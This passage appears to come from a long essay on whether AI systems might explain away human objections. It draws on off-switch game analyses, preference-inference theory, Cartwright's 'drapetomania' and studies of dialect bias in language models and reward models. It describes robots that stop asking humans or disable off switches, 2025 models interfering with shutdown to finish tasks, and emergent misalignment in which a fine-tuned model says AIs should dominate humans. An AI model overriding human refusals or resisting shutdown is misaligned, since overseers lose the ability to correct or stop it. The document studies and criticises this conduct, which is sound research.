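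However, real people make the same mistake over and over. A man who wants to give up smoking may light a cigarette every morning for years, and a machine using the Boltzmann model would become more and more certain that he wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such repeated errors distort the inference. The natural remedy is to add *systematic* errors to the model, such as a habit of overvaluing the next five minutes. This would help the smoker, but it would also remove the protection that the Boltzmann model gives people who persist. A machine that can assume a systematic error could attribute thirty refusals, or eight billion, to the same bias.

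### The same behaviour fits opposite wants

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observation is enough on its own to show which biases people have. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants.

Take the earlier example of an AI that offers to move people out of their bodies and into a simulation. Ann refuses every time. Here are three explanations, with numbers for how much she wants each outcome:

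| Value to Ann of staying | Value to Ann of moving | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks what she wants most | Stays |
| −1 | 0 | Picks what she wants least | Stays |
| 0 | 0 | Stays, whatever she wants | Stays |

All three explanations fit everything Ann has done, and they will fit everything she does in future if each is extended to cover her other choices. If the first is right, the AI should leave her alone. If the second is right, it should move her at once, and if the third is right, what the AI does makes no difference to her.

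*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, notes that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and that this doesn't matter for prediction because either theory will do. It matters a great deal in Ann's case, because the AI has to act on one of the explanations.

The second explanation looks absurd, and scientists normally get rid of absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A sensible account of a human being is long, because it has to describe both what the person wants and a great many biases. The account on which the person wants nothing is among the shortest. And anyone who has the sensible account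 can get its opposite by reversing what the person wants and also reversing how she chooses, which adds almost nothing to the program. (These lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was the shortest, so the result assumes a reasonable language. Nobody has settled what makes one reasonable.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that it can't get from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A later paper, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), adds that anyone who knows how a person behaves and how she is irrational can deduce her preferences. So whoever chooses the noise model in effect also chooses which preferences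 the machine will infer from a person's behavior.

The result is less alarming for present systems than it may sound. People mostly agree about when somebody is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share the assumptions a machine would need. Human writing contains millions of such judgements, and a language model trained on it will presumably pick up many of them. It would give a very low probability to the claim that Ann always does the opposite of what she wants. But an AI that examined its own beliefs might notice that it had inherited these assumptions and could drop them without contradicting any fact about human behaviour.

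### When a machine should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how much it matters if a machine treats people as unreliable. It models a robot whose only goal is to do what is good for a particular human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can take a given action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

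Take the action from before, worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 = 1.1$$

If the robot asks a person who never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so asking is worth $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer at a rate $r$ (an error rate here, not a rank). She allows the good action with probability $1-r$ and the bad one with probability $r$, so asking is worth

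$$0.7 \times 2\,(1-r) - 0.3\,r = 1.4 - 1.7r$$

This is more than 1.1 only if $r$ is below $0.3/1.7$, or about 0.18. A robot that believes she errs 10% of the time will ask her, but one that believes she errs 20% of the time will go ahead without asking, because it expects that to be better for her.

The robot estimates $r$ itself and could easily get it wrong in its own favour. Someone who never errs would veto this action in the 30% of cases where it is bad. If the robot assumed its proposals were good and counted every veto as a mistake, it would estimate her error rate at 30%, well above the limit. It would then stop asking her, even though she was always right, and would get no more vetoes that could correct its estimate.

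The two kinds of error don't count equally either. If she sometimes allows bad actions but never vetoes good ones, asking is worth $1.4 - 0.3r$, which never falls below 1.1. Someone who says yes to everything leaves the robot no worse off than if it hadn't asked. So a robot can justify bypassing a person only by believing that she refuses things that are good for her. In a dispute with an AI, people would most need it to respect their refusals.

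A more confident robot tolerates fewer errors. Here is the same calculation for different probabilities that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of asking someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.10 | 1.40 | 17.6% |
| 90% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |

A superintelligence would presumably be confident about many things, and few people are right 99.5% of the time. But high stakes can still make asking worthwhile. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −1, a robot that was 99% sure of its plan would still ask anyone it expected to be wrong less than about a third of the time. An AI that took seriously how bad its mistakes could be would have a good reason to keep asking, though it would also be the one estimating how bad they could be.

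Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value of an action follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its incentive to ask is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,k$$

Here $k$ is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess, and $s$ measures how strongly her answers correlate with the action's real value. The robot asks when $\Delta$ is positive. If it assumes her answers are unrelated to the value, $s$ is zero, so it has no reason to ask and would treat the possibility of her switching it off as a random hazard.

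It is sometimes right to treat a person's preferences as noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and the child can't judge its driving. They add that the same reasoning wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But a superintelligence might consider all of us as unreliable as toddlers, and under the formula it would then hide the switch from us.

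Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat error as a fixed probability of choosing wrongly, as the example above does. They show that a person who errs is mathematically the same as a rational person who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for her. In those cases whatever one gains the other loses, so the robot treats her as an opponent to defeat, even though its purpose is still only her good.

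### Correcting people can serve them better

Machines should not always do as people tell them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses a person's orders to learn what she wants and then does what seems best. They proved that the second robot, if its model of her is right, never does worse on average than the first. The two do equally well only if they always act alike, and obeying every order is the best policy only if the person never errs. The obedient robot carries out her mistaken orders, whereas the second can compare a new order with hundreds of earlier ones and detect that it doesn't fit.

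The more errors people make, the more they eventually gain from a robot like this, although it learns about them more slowly. Milli and colleagues simulated a person choosing among ten actions that differed in ten features. As the robot learned, its advantage over blind obedience grew and it obeyed less often, until it followed the person's orders only when they were the best ones. A good assistant would do this, but to an observer it would look the same as a machine that had started ignoring orders.

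All of this depends on the robot having the right model of what people care about. A robot whose model included features that didn't matter to the person obeyed more than it needed to, but its advantage still reached the maximum in the end. When the model left out features that did matter, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed, so in the paper's words, the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret."

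A robot that overlooks something a person cares about can mistake her sensible choice for an error. For example, a robot is helping Ann choose one of three flats and assumes she cares only about space and light. The first flat has little of either, the second has a moderate amount of both, and the third has a lot of both. If Ann likes space and light, she should take the third, and if she dislikes them, she should take the first. She orders the robot to take the second because her sister lives next door. No combination of tastes for space and light makes the second flat the best one, so the robot will treat her order as a mistake and never follow it, however often she repeats it.

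Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to detect this. For an initial period, it obeys every order and checks whether its best guess about the person, based on that order alone, would lead it to the same action. With the right features, it nearly always should. If many orders fail the check, the robot concludes that its model is probably missing something and continues to obey. In simulations with ten trial orders, a robot that used this check did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't.

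These experiments are very simple. Each choice was independent of the last, and the simulated person erred according to a Boltzmann model. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err this way. The test also relies on a particular estimation method that initially gives people the benefit of the doubt. But the experiments show that a machine can treat orders it can't explain as evidence against its own model, without knowing which feature the model is missing. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience until their models are better.

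### Doubt, and options that people can't compare

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a robot that has to learn from what a human tells it. The human sends the robot a list of her choices, such as which of two risottos she prefers when they differ only in the amount of butter. The robot uses these to estimate how much she values each option and how uncertain those estimates are. If she never errs, the robot never does better by disabling its off switch. If she sometimes errs, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Even then, it may disable the switch if it trusts her judgement less than its own.

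This holds even if the robot's certainty is unjustified. A machine that has learned a single estimate of people's values, with no measure of doubt, will behave as though it knew them perfectly. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend methods that track uncertainty, and warn against standard neural networks that give only a single estimate. They also find that if communication carries a penalty, a robot without doubt will disable its switch even when the human never errs, because asking would incur the penalty and teach it nothing. For an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people, waiting for a human answer could seem like a considerable penalty.

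*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, deals with options that people can't compare. Someone choosing between a job abroad and living near an elderly parent may find neither option better, but not find them equally good either. Her preferences are then *incomplete*. Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and requiring them to pick one. A person who has to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system built on the assumption that one of them must be better for her will treat this change as a mistake.

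In the off-switch example, she could lose the right to be asked because of this. Suppose she can't compare the options in 40% of the questions the machine asks her, and she answers the rest perfectly. If she chooses at random when she can't compare, the machine will count half of those choices as errors. That gives her an error rate of 20% overall, which is above the 18% limit. If the machine applies the same rate to her judgments of its own proposals, it will stop asking her, although she hasn't made any mistakes.

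The remedy is to let people answer that they can't choose, and to have the machine learn several scales of value for each person instead of one. A person's divided answers then count as information about what they care about. In their first paper, Benavoli and colleagues find that the conditions for deferring stay much the same when people have several scales. They expect such a machine to defer more often, because several scales are harder to learn than one, which leaves it less certain. Allowing incomplete preferences removes one way the machine could mistake a real conflict for incompetence, but it doesn't protect anyone from a machine that is already certain.

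The last part of the second paper proposes taking some decisions out of the calculation. An instruction to shut down would have *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of success at a task could outweigh it. A robot built this way would not need an estimate of $r$ when someone told it to stop. Benavoli and colleagues admit that a machine would find this priority hard to learn from people's choices, so its developers would probably have to build it in. They also cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The experiments show that some 2025 models didn't give shutdown priority over everything else, but they don't show that the models thought the human was mistaken.

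### Cartwright's diagnosis of escape

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, published a paper blaming slaves' escapes on a disease he called drapetomania. It appeared in a reputable medical journal, according to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005), and also in a magazine read by slaveholders. PBS's *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, which introduces the magazine version, describes him as highly respected and widely published.

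Cartwright, in *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, called slaves' running away a disease of the mind like any other kind of insanity, and mostly curable. In his account, its only definite symptom was the escape itself. He thought owners could almost entirely prevent it, even on the border of a free state, by giving slaves enough food and fuel, a house for each family and protection from abuse, while keeping them submissive. He told owners to treat slaves "like children" and to punish any who tried to raise themselves to their master's level, claiming this was for the slaves' own good.

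Cartwright claimed that a second disease made slaves work carelessly, break tools, damage crops and quarrel with overseers. Overseers called it "rascality". Northern doctors had noticed the same behaviour and thought slavery caused it. Cartwright blamed liberty instead, claiming that free Black people had the disease more often and that nearly all of them had it unless a white person directed them.

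Cartwright knew a good deal about what slaves wanted. He noticed that they ran away from owners who starved, frightened or beat them, and he advised owners to find out why a slave was growing sullen and remove the cause. His model of their wants included food, warmth, family and safety, but it left out freedom, as the robot's model of Ann left out her sister. He therefore couldn't explain the escape of a well-fed slave as a reasonable choice. He explained it as an illness or as the fault of an owner who had been too familiar, and he recommended whipping slaves who were sullen for no cause he could see.

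Nothing the slaves did could have shown Cartwright that he was wrong. If they stayed, he concluded that they were content under good management. If they ran away or worked badly, he diagnosed an illness, and if they were free and lived as they liked, he considered them even more ill. He treated escape, about the clearest objection a slave could make, as a symptom, just as Hoche did with his patients' wishes.

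Cartwright's diagnosis may have been a rationalisation, since he was defending an institution from which white Southerners profited. An AI might have nothing to gain by misjudging people, but one that wanted their resources would have something to gain from finding that the owners didn't really want them. An AI would also know far more psychology than Cartwright did, but more knowledge wouldn't necessarily have corrected his error, because he could fit each new fact into the diagnosis.

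### Correcting a mistake or dismissing a person

An AI must sometimes correct people to serve them well, but if it can explain away any objection, it might do anything to them. Several tests help distinguish correcting people from dismissing them, although each has gaps.

One test is whether the person would endorse the correction. If Ann asks for a flight on 31 June, an assistant can point out that June has thirty days, and she will thank it. A smoker may ask a friend in advance to hide his cigarettes and ignore his pleas. In both cases the person's own judgement supports the correction, whereas a runaway slave would not have endorsed Cartwright's treatment.

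Endorsement is weaker evidence when it comes afterwards from someone the AI has changed. An AI could force everybody into the simulation, adjust their minds until they were glad, and then report that everyone approved. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent is overriding people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their choices serve those preferences badly. This seems right, but an AI could apply this test only if it knew the preferences, which are what is in dispute. Endorsement is safer to rely on when people give it beforehand, or later when they are free to change their minds and go back.

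Another test is whether any objection could count as evidence against the machine's model. This one has an exact form. A refusal carries information only if the machine thinks people are more likely to refuse a bad action than a good one:

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{bad for her})}{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{good for her})} > 1$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.5 the ratio was about 49, and with a $\beta$ of 10 it was 1.17. If the ratio is exactly 1, her refusals will not change the machine's confidence, however many times she refuses. Cartwright's ratio for escape was close to 1, because he expected slaves to run whether or not slavery was good for them. Anyone can ask a machine or a doctor what people would have to do to show that they mean it. If there is no answer, people's objections have no effect on the decision, even if the machine records every one.

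A ratio slightly above 1 would pass this test and still give people's preferences almost no weight, so it also matters whether the alleged error predicts anything besides the disagreement. Suppose the AI thinks that Ann refuses the simulation only because she is afraid. Fear of something unfamiliar usually fades with time and information, so the AI could let her visit for an afternoon, answer her questions and wait a year. If Ann still refused, and others who knew the simulation well refused as often as everyone else, the AI should become less confident that fear explains her refusal. Cartwright made a similar prediction when he wrote that slaves who were kindly treated and kept submissive could not run away. But he could blame any escape on an owner who had treated slaves as equals, so his prediction could hardly fail.

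The toddler in the car is a hard case for these tests. The child won't endorse being strapped in, but nobody thinks the car should turn round because of the screaming. Ignoring the screaming differs from Cartwright's dismissals, partly because the child will probably agree with the decision in twenty years, and partly because the parents can judge the car's driving and complain. If a superintelligence put every human in the child's position, nobody would fill the parents' role, and it would have to judge its own decisions. It could still use Milli and colleagues' check, which counts the human orders that its model of people can't explain. An AI that was sure it understood people would have little reason to run the check, so its developers would have to require it before the AI became that sure.

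## Learning discredited theories from training data

People have already written most of the argument an AI would need to discount humans. Language models learn by predicting text, which almost certainly includes Galton on civic worth, Hoche on "mental death" and Cartwright on runaway slaves. A model could learn a false claim from this writing, such as that Black people have thicker skin than white people. It could also learn a *hidden association*, a link between a group and a trait that affects its judgements but that it never states. Or it could learn the argument's five-step pattern, which begins with a trait and ends with experts nobody can challenge, and apply it to beings the eugenicists never thought about.

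In the formula for a person's claim, $c = w(r)\,b$, false claims and hidden associations lead a model to misjudge the person's rank $r$ or what the person stands to gain or lose, $b$. Better information could in principle correct both mistakes. The form of the argument makes the weight $w$ depend on rank, and an AI could weight people this way even with perfectly accurate information. Researchers have found false claims and hidden associations in working models, but the idea that a superintelligence would apply the form of the argument to humanity as a whole is conjecture.

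### False claims in medicine

Doctors who test a patient's lungs compare the result with what an equation predicts for a healthy person. Older equations included a term for Black race, a practice scientists have since refuted, according to *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026). To use invented numbers, an equation might predict 4 litres of air for a white man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height. If each breathes out 3.2 litres, the white man reaches 80% of his predicted value and may get further tests, while the Black man reaches 91% and is sent home without them.

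For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medicine and common misconceptions about race. According to *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, Bard, ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 gave race-based answers about lung capacity, skin thickness and kidney function. Such beliefs may affect treatment. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) notes that doctors undertreat Black patients' pain compared with white patients', probably because they underestimate it.

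A follow-up suggests that developers can remove at least some of these claims. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, on the same nine questions. The model rejected the premises of the questions about the genetic basis of race, lung capacity and brain size, and the specialist raters agreed that those answers contained no bias. A closer reading of all nine answers still found some of the faults that Omiye and colleagues had reported. Nine questions is also a small test, and a developer who knows them can fix those answers without fixing the model's answers to other questions.

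Stereotypes are harder to remove than false statements because a text can convey them without any single sentence being wrong. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined 36,000 imaginary patient histories written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, models that work through a problem before answering. The histories frequently repeated racial and gender stereotypes about common conditions. A story about a Black patient with high blood pressure isn't false, and the stereotype shows only when someone counts thousands of such stories. The pattern isn't universal, since *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* found no over-representation of Black or Hispanic patients across the cancers and the three tools it tested.

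### The matched-dialect test

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of hidden associations. Its results are now dated, since the newest of the 12 models tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They gave a model one version at a time, asked what a person who says this tends to be like without mentioning race, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible adjective.

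For an adjective $x$, the score is the average over all pairs of

$$\ln \frac{p(x \mid \text{dialect version})}{p(x \mid \text{standard version})}$$

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, that pair contributes $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference on average. The researchers also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. These are more realistic because people who speak differently also tend to write about different things, but that means a gap between the two sets may come from the subject matter.

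The adjectives that the models linked to the dialect were more negative than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys from 1933 to 2012, and they most closely resembled those from 1933. GPT-4 linked the dialect most strongly to "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers named African Americans instead, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

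Hofmann and colleagues then tested the models' decisions by asking them to match speakers to jobs. The models linked standard English to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and the dialect to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The more prestigious a job was, the less the models tended to associate it with the dialect, though the association accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

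In mock trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others. These percentages pool the paired and unpaired tweets, so part of the gap could reflect what people were writing about. The overall rates mean very little because the tweets, such as one about a bad dream, aren't evidence of a crime. The differences between groups matter more because they suggest that associations with a way of speaking can affect decisions about punishment.

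### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues examined how training on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a model's answers, affects prejudice. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did, and scored each model's top adjectives for favourability on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
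| Adjectives for African Americans, named as a group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Feedback greatly improved what the model said about African Americans when they were explicitly named. The change for dialect speakers was small and well within chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to hide their racism, but the word "hide" may suggest more intent than the data support. Raters reward and punish what they can see, so they would notice an insult aimed at Black people, but not that a model had become slightly more likely to call the writer of a particular tweet lazy.

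Two models are also a small sample, and GPT-3.5 may have differed from GPT-3 in other ways. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment. They applied three methods of preference training to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and tested it for hidden associations before and after. The associations barely changed, which supports the main finding.

Other findings had weaker support. The models that Barnhart and colleagues tested were negative about African Americans even when the prompt named the group, so their bias was largely overt. Llama 3 also linked the dialect to both very bad and very good traits, and standard English to neutral ones. The link between the dialect and low-prestige jobs was strongest in unpaired texts, where the subject matter can differ as well as the dialect.

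The tools developers use for feedback can also be biased. Since people can't rate millions of answers, developers often train a *reward model* to predict their ratings, and use its scores to train the language model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on questions and answers in mainstream English and in machine translations into African American English. The reward models agreed with the preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the dialect it gave the higher score to an answer that revealed the number.

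All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of a text than to its machine translation into the dialect. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 tended to score the dialect version higher, though two of those differences were not statistically significant. The translations may have scored lower because they were awkward, since speakers of the dialect had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural. The test with human-written texts is also limited, because the reward models had to score those texts without a question for them to answer. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general bias against the dialect.

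### Do newer models do better?

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 new pairs of texts. Models answered yes or no to questions about each text or its writer. Changing a text from standard English to the dialect lowered the share of "yes" answers by 77 percentage points on whether the tone was professional, 69 on whether the speaker was educated and 31 on whether the speaker was hireable. The share fell for all 19 models on all three questions.

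The lower ratings for professional tone may partly reflect convention accurately, since many employers do regard the dialect as unprofessional. That justification is weaker for hireability, and it doesn't apply to intelligence, which 16 of the 19 models rated lower for the dialect speaker.

Törnberg's other experiment changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as *more* hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average, but 18 of them also rated the people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Famous studies have examined name discrimination by employers, and anyone can test a model for it by swapping two names. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected this bias because auditors could easily see it, and left the others in place. Hofmann and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-3.5.

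In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) took the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used and had three models rate each one for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, the gaps between dialects were mostly small to moderate. When they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, the gaps grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank a shortlist is asking for a similar side-by-side comparison. Training one model to give both versions equal scores narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

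Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues had found less bias when the group was explicit, but they named a race rather than a dialect. Training may have reduced the bias triggered by the words "Black" and "African American" without doing the same for the names of dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) likewise found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it contained text in the dialect.

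Abdullah and Orji (2026) found the smallest effects. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, they had ten open models assess people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. The dialect made negative adjectives about 17% more probable on average, but replacing the tweets with trivial differences, such as whether the person likes red or blue, moved the probabilities almost as much. In the roommate test, the dialect raised the probability of both "dirty" and "clean", so some of the effect seems to be a general reaction to unusual text.

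None of these studies repeats the mock trials, so they leave open whether a current model would still convict more dialect speakers. They do show that models released well after GPT-4 judge people by dialect, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers ask.

### Is this inherited race science?

A model can associate a dialect with negative traits without having learned any theory of race. The contrast between German dialects and standard German is mainly one of region and prestige, yet in the study of these dialects, GPT-5 Mini linked dialect speakers with "uneducated" almost perfectly. Models may simply have learned that educated people write the standard language.

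Abdullah and Orji tried to separate race from prestige by including two Nigerian varieties, a formal standard English and Pidgin, a widely spoken vernacular that many people look down on. The models were more negative about Pidgin than about standard American English, but less negative about formal Nigerian English, although both varieties point to Nigerian speakers. So prestige matters, but it can't explain why, as neighbours, African American speakers came across as "shady" and Pidgin speakers above all as "foreign".

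The two penalised varieties were also harder for the models to predict, which suggests that unfamiliarity partly explains the penalty. Across the four varieties, negative judgements increased almost linearly with difficulty, but four points are weak evidence of a trend, and language models had written the Nigerian sentences. Hofmann and colleagues did test whether a general dismissal of dialects or of nonstandard writing could explain their result, and concluded that neither could adequately explain it.

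Models have learned associations about race, class and schooling that no one meant to teach them, and ordinary safety training has left many of these in place. This is some reason to expect other inherited patterns to survive training too, but it doesn't show that any model has inherited Galton's reasoning.

People can also supply the discredited reasoning themselves. In *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, Sublime (2024) describes systems that claim to detect criminality, personality or sexual orientation from a photograph of a face. He compares them to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century doctor who thought that criminality was inborn and visible in a person's features. A program finds a correlation between certain features and a label in its training data, and its designers or users treat the correlation as a cause. This repeats the first steps of the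 eugenic argument, which are to posit a trait and a way to measure it. But the designers choose the label and the customers decide what to do with the score, so these systems are better evidence of people's habits than of what a language model learns from text.

### Narrow training and hostility to humans

The dialect results concern differences between groups of humans. The nearest thing to evidence about humans as a whole is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The training examples contained no opinions about humanity, yet when the researchers asked the trained model about other subjects, it sometimes said that AIs should dominate humans and sometimes gave dangerous advice.

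The new examples didn't teach these opinions, so the model must have drawn on something it had learned earlier. It had presumably read many such statements but didn't normally repeat them until a small change in training led it to. A model might likewise have learned eugenic reasoning that it doesn't normally express, and developers might accidentally bring it out while training the model to do something else. Nobody has demonstrated this for eugenic reasoning.

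One rival explanation is that the model had learned to play a villain. Fiction is full of machines that want to rule humanity, and a model playing a malicious AI may repeat their lines. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, training on the same code didn't produce the hostility. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about its author's intentions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper from OpenAI, supports the explanation more directly, since it traced much of the effect to internal patterns that correspond to a kind of character.

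A model that says AIs should dominate humans may only be playing a villain, who needs no argument for that conclusion. Eugenic-style exclusion requires deriving the conclusion from a ranking. Researchers could look for a ranking by asking the model for its reasons and then changing the facts. If its stated reason is that humans are less intelligent and should therefore obey, they could describe a human who is more intelligent than any AI. A model reasoning from rank would have to exempt her, whereas one playing a villain would probably give another reason why she should obey.

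### The same data contain the refutations

The training data that teaches models about eugenics also contains the objections to it. A model trained on Cartwright's diagnosis has very likely also been trained on memoirs by people who escaped slavery and explained clearly why they ran. Histories of the Nazi killing programme describe the patients and quote their families. Since 1945, far more people have probably written to condemn eugenics than to defend it, and a model trained to predict all this text has had to learn the objections as thoroughly as the theory. Current chatbots usually condemn eugenics when asked about it, and explain why.

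When asked about brain size, Med-PaLM 2 avoided an offensive answer and also identified the false premise in the question. A model trained on accounts of how Galton misused Booth's survey should be better at spotting the same mistake elsewhere, just as a doctor who has studied famous misdiagnoses is less likely to repeat them. On this view, deleting race science from the training data would do harm, because a model that was never trained on its arguments might fail to recognise them in a user's message or in its own reasoning.

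Refutations of these theories work very well against false claims, because they are mostly about facts. They work less well against hidden associations, which a model might not detect in itself. Hofmann and colleagues found such associations in models that described African Americans positively.

An AI that has learned only that eugenicists got their facts wrong may be unprepared for an argument about humans and superintelligences that doesn't depend on Galton's factual mistakes. It could still think that a *correct* ranking settles whose claims count. The victims' testimony gives it a better reason to doubt this. Somebody who describes being sterilised against her will is usually objecting to what other people thought a test entitled them to do, and her objection would still apply if the test had been accurate.

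### Does condemning eugenics mean rejecting its premises?

A model can condemn eugenics without condemning everything that other people call eugenics, and it may be right to. It can consistently approve of a test for a fatal infant disease and oppose forced sterilisation. The premise that matters here is that a person's rank determines what they have a claim to.

Existing results suggest that condemnation doesn't reliably carry over to this step. In Jotautaitė and colleagues' medicine dilemmas, models' choices seemed to depend on people's capacities, although developers had presumably trained the models to speak respectfully of disabled people. GPT-4o's forced choices produced unequal exchange rates between nationalities. Neither result proves that a model accepts the premise, because both have other possible explanations.

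A direct test would ask a model, in four versions, whether those who reason better have stronger claims to scarce resources. The first version would call the idea eugenics, and the second would leave the word out. The third would replace disabled and non-disabled people with two imaginary species, and the fourth would compare humans with a superintelligence. A model that objected only when the word appeared would have learned a taboo. One that defended disabled people but ranked the superintelligence above humans would have learned to protect particular victims. One that rejected the idea in every version would at least have learned the right objection, though a philosopher such as Kagan, who thinks status rises with capacity, would consider that objection mistaken.

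Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because developers could train a model on these questions as easily as they trained models not to penalise Black names. Researchers would also have to test the model on decisions that don't mention fairness, as Hofmann and colleagues did when they changed only the grammar of a tweet.

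## Reasoning when the people affected cannot object

A language model can learn every published objection to eugenics and still never face one from the people it affects. The argument that this matters is one about an AI's reasoning, and an AI wouldn't have to accept it:

1. Those who hold power over others tend to make moral mistakes in their own favour.
2. Objections from the people affected are among the best ways to expose such mistakes, particularly when those people are hard to ignore.
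3. Humans might have no effective way to object to a superintelligence.
4. So a superintelligence that reached a wrong conclusion about humans might never find out.

Deciding what happens to people without letting them speak is unfair, and it can also make the decision less accurate. An objection can supply a fact that the person deciding didn't have. The robot that mistook Ann's choice of flat for an error could have learned about her sister by asking. An objection can also make someone re-examine an argument he had no incentive to question because its conclusion suited him.

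### Anderson on the abolition of slavery

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how people can tell that a change in a society's norms is progress without assuming that their own side was right. She proposes judging the process that produced the change. There is reason to trust a new norm if people reached it by a method that reduces bias, or by trying out a new way of living and learning from it. In the Examining Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she compares this to a drug trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who got the placebo. Such a trial can still be wrong, but it deserves more confidence than one without that precaution.

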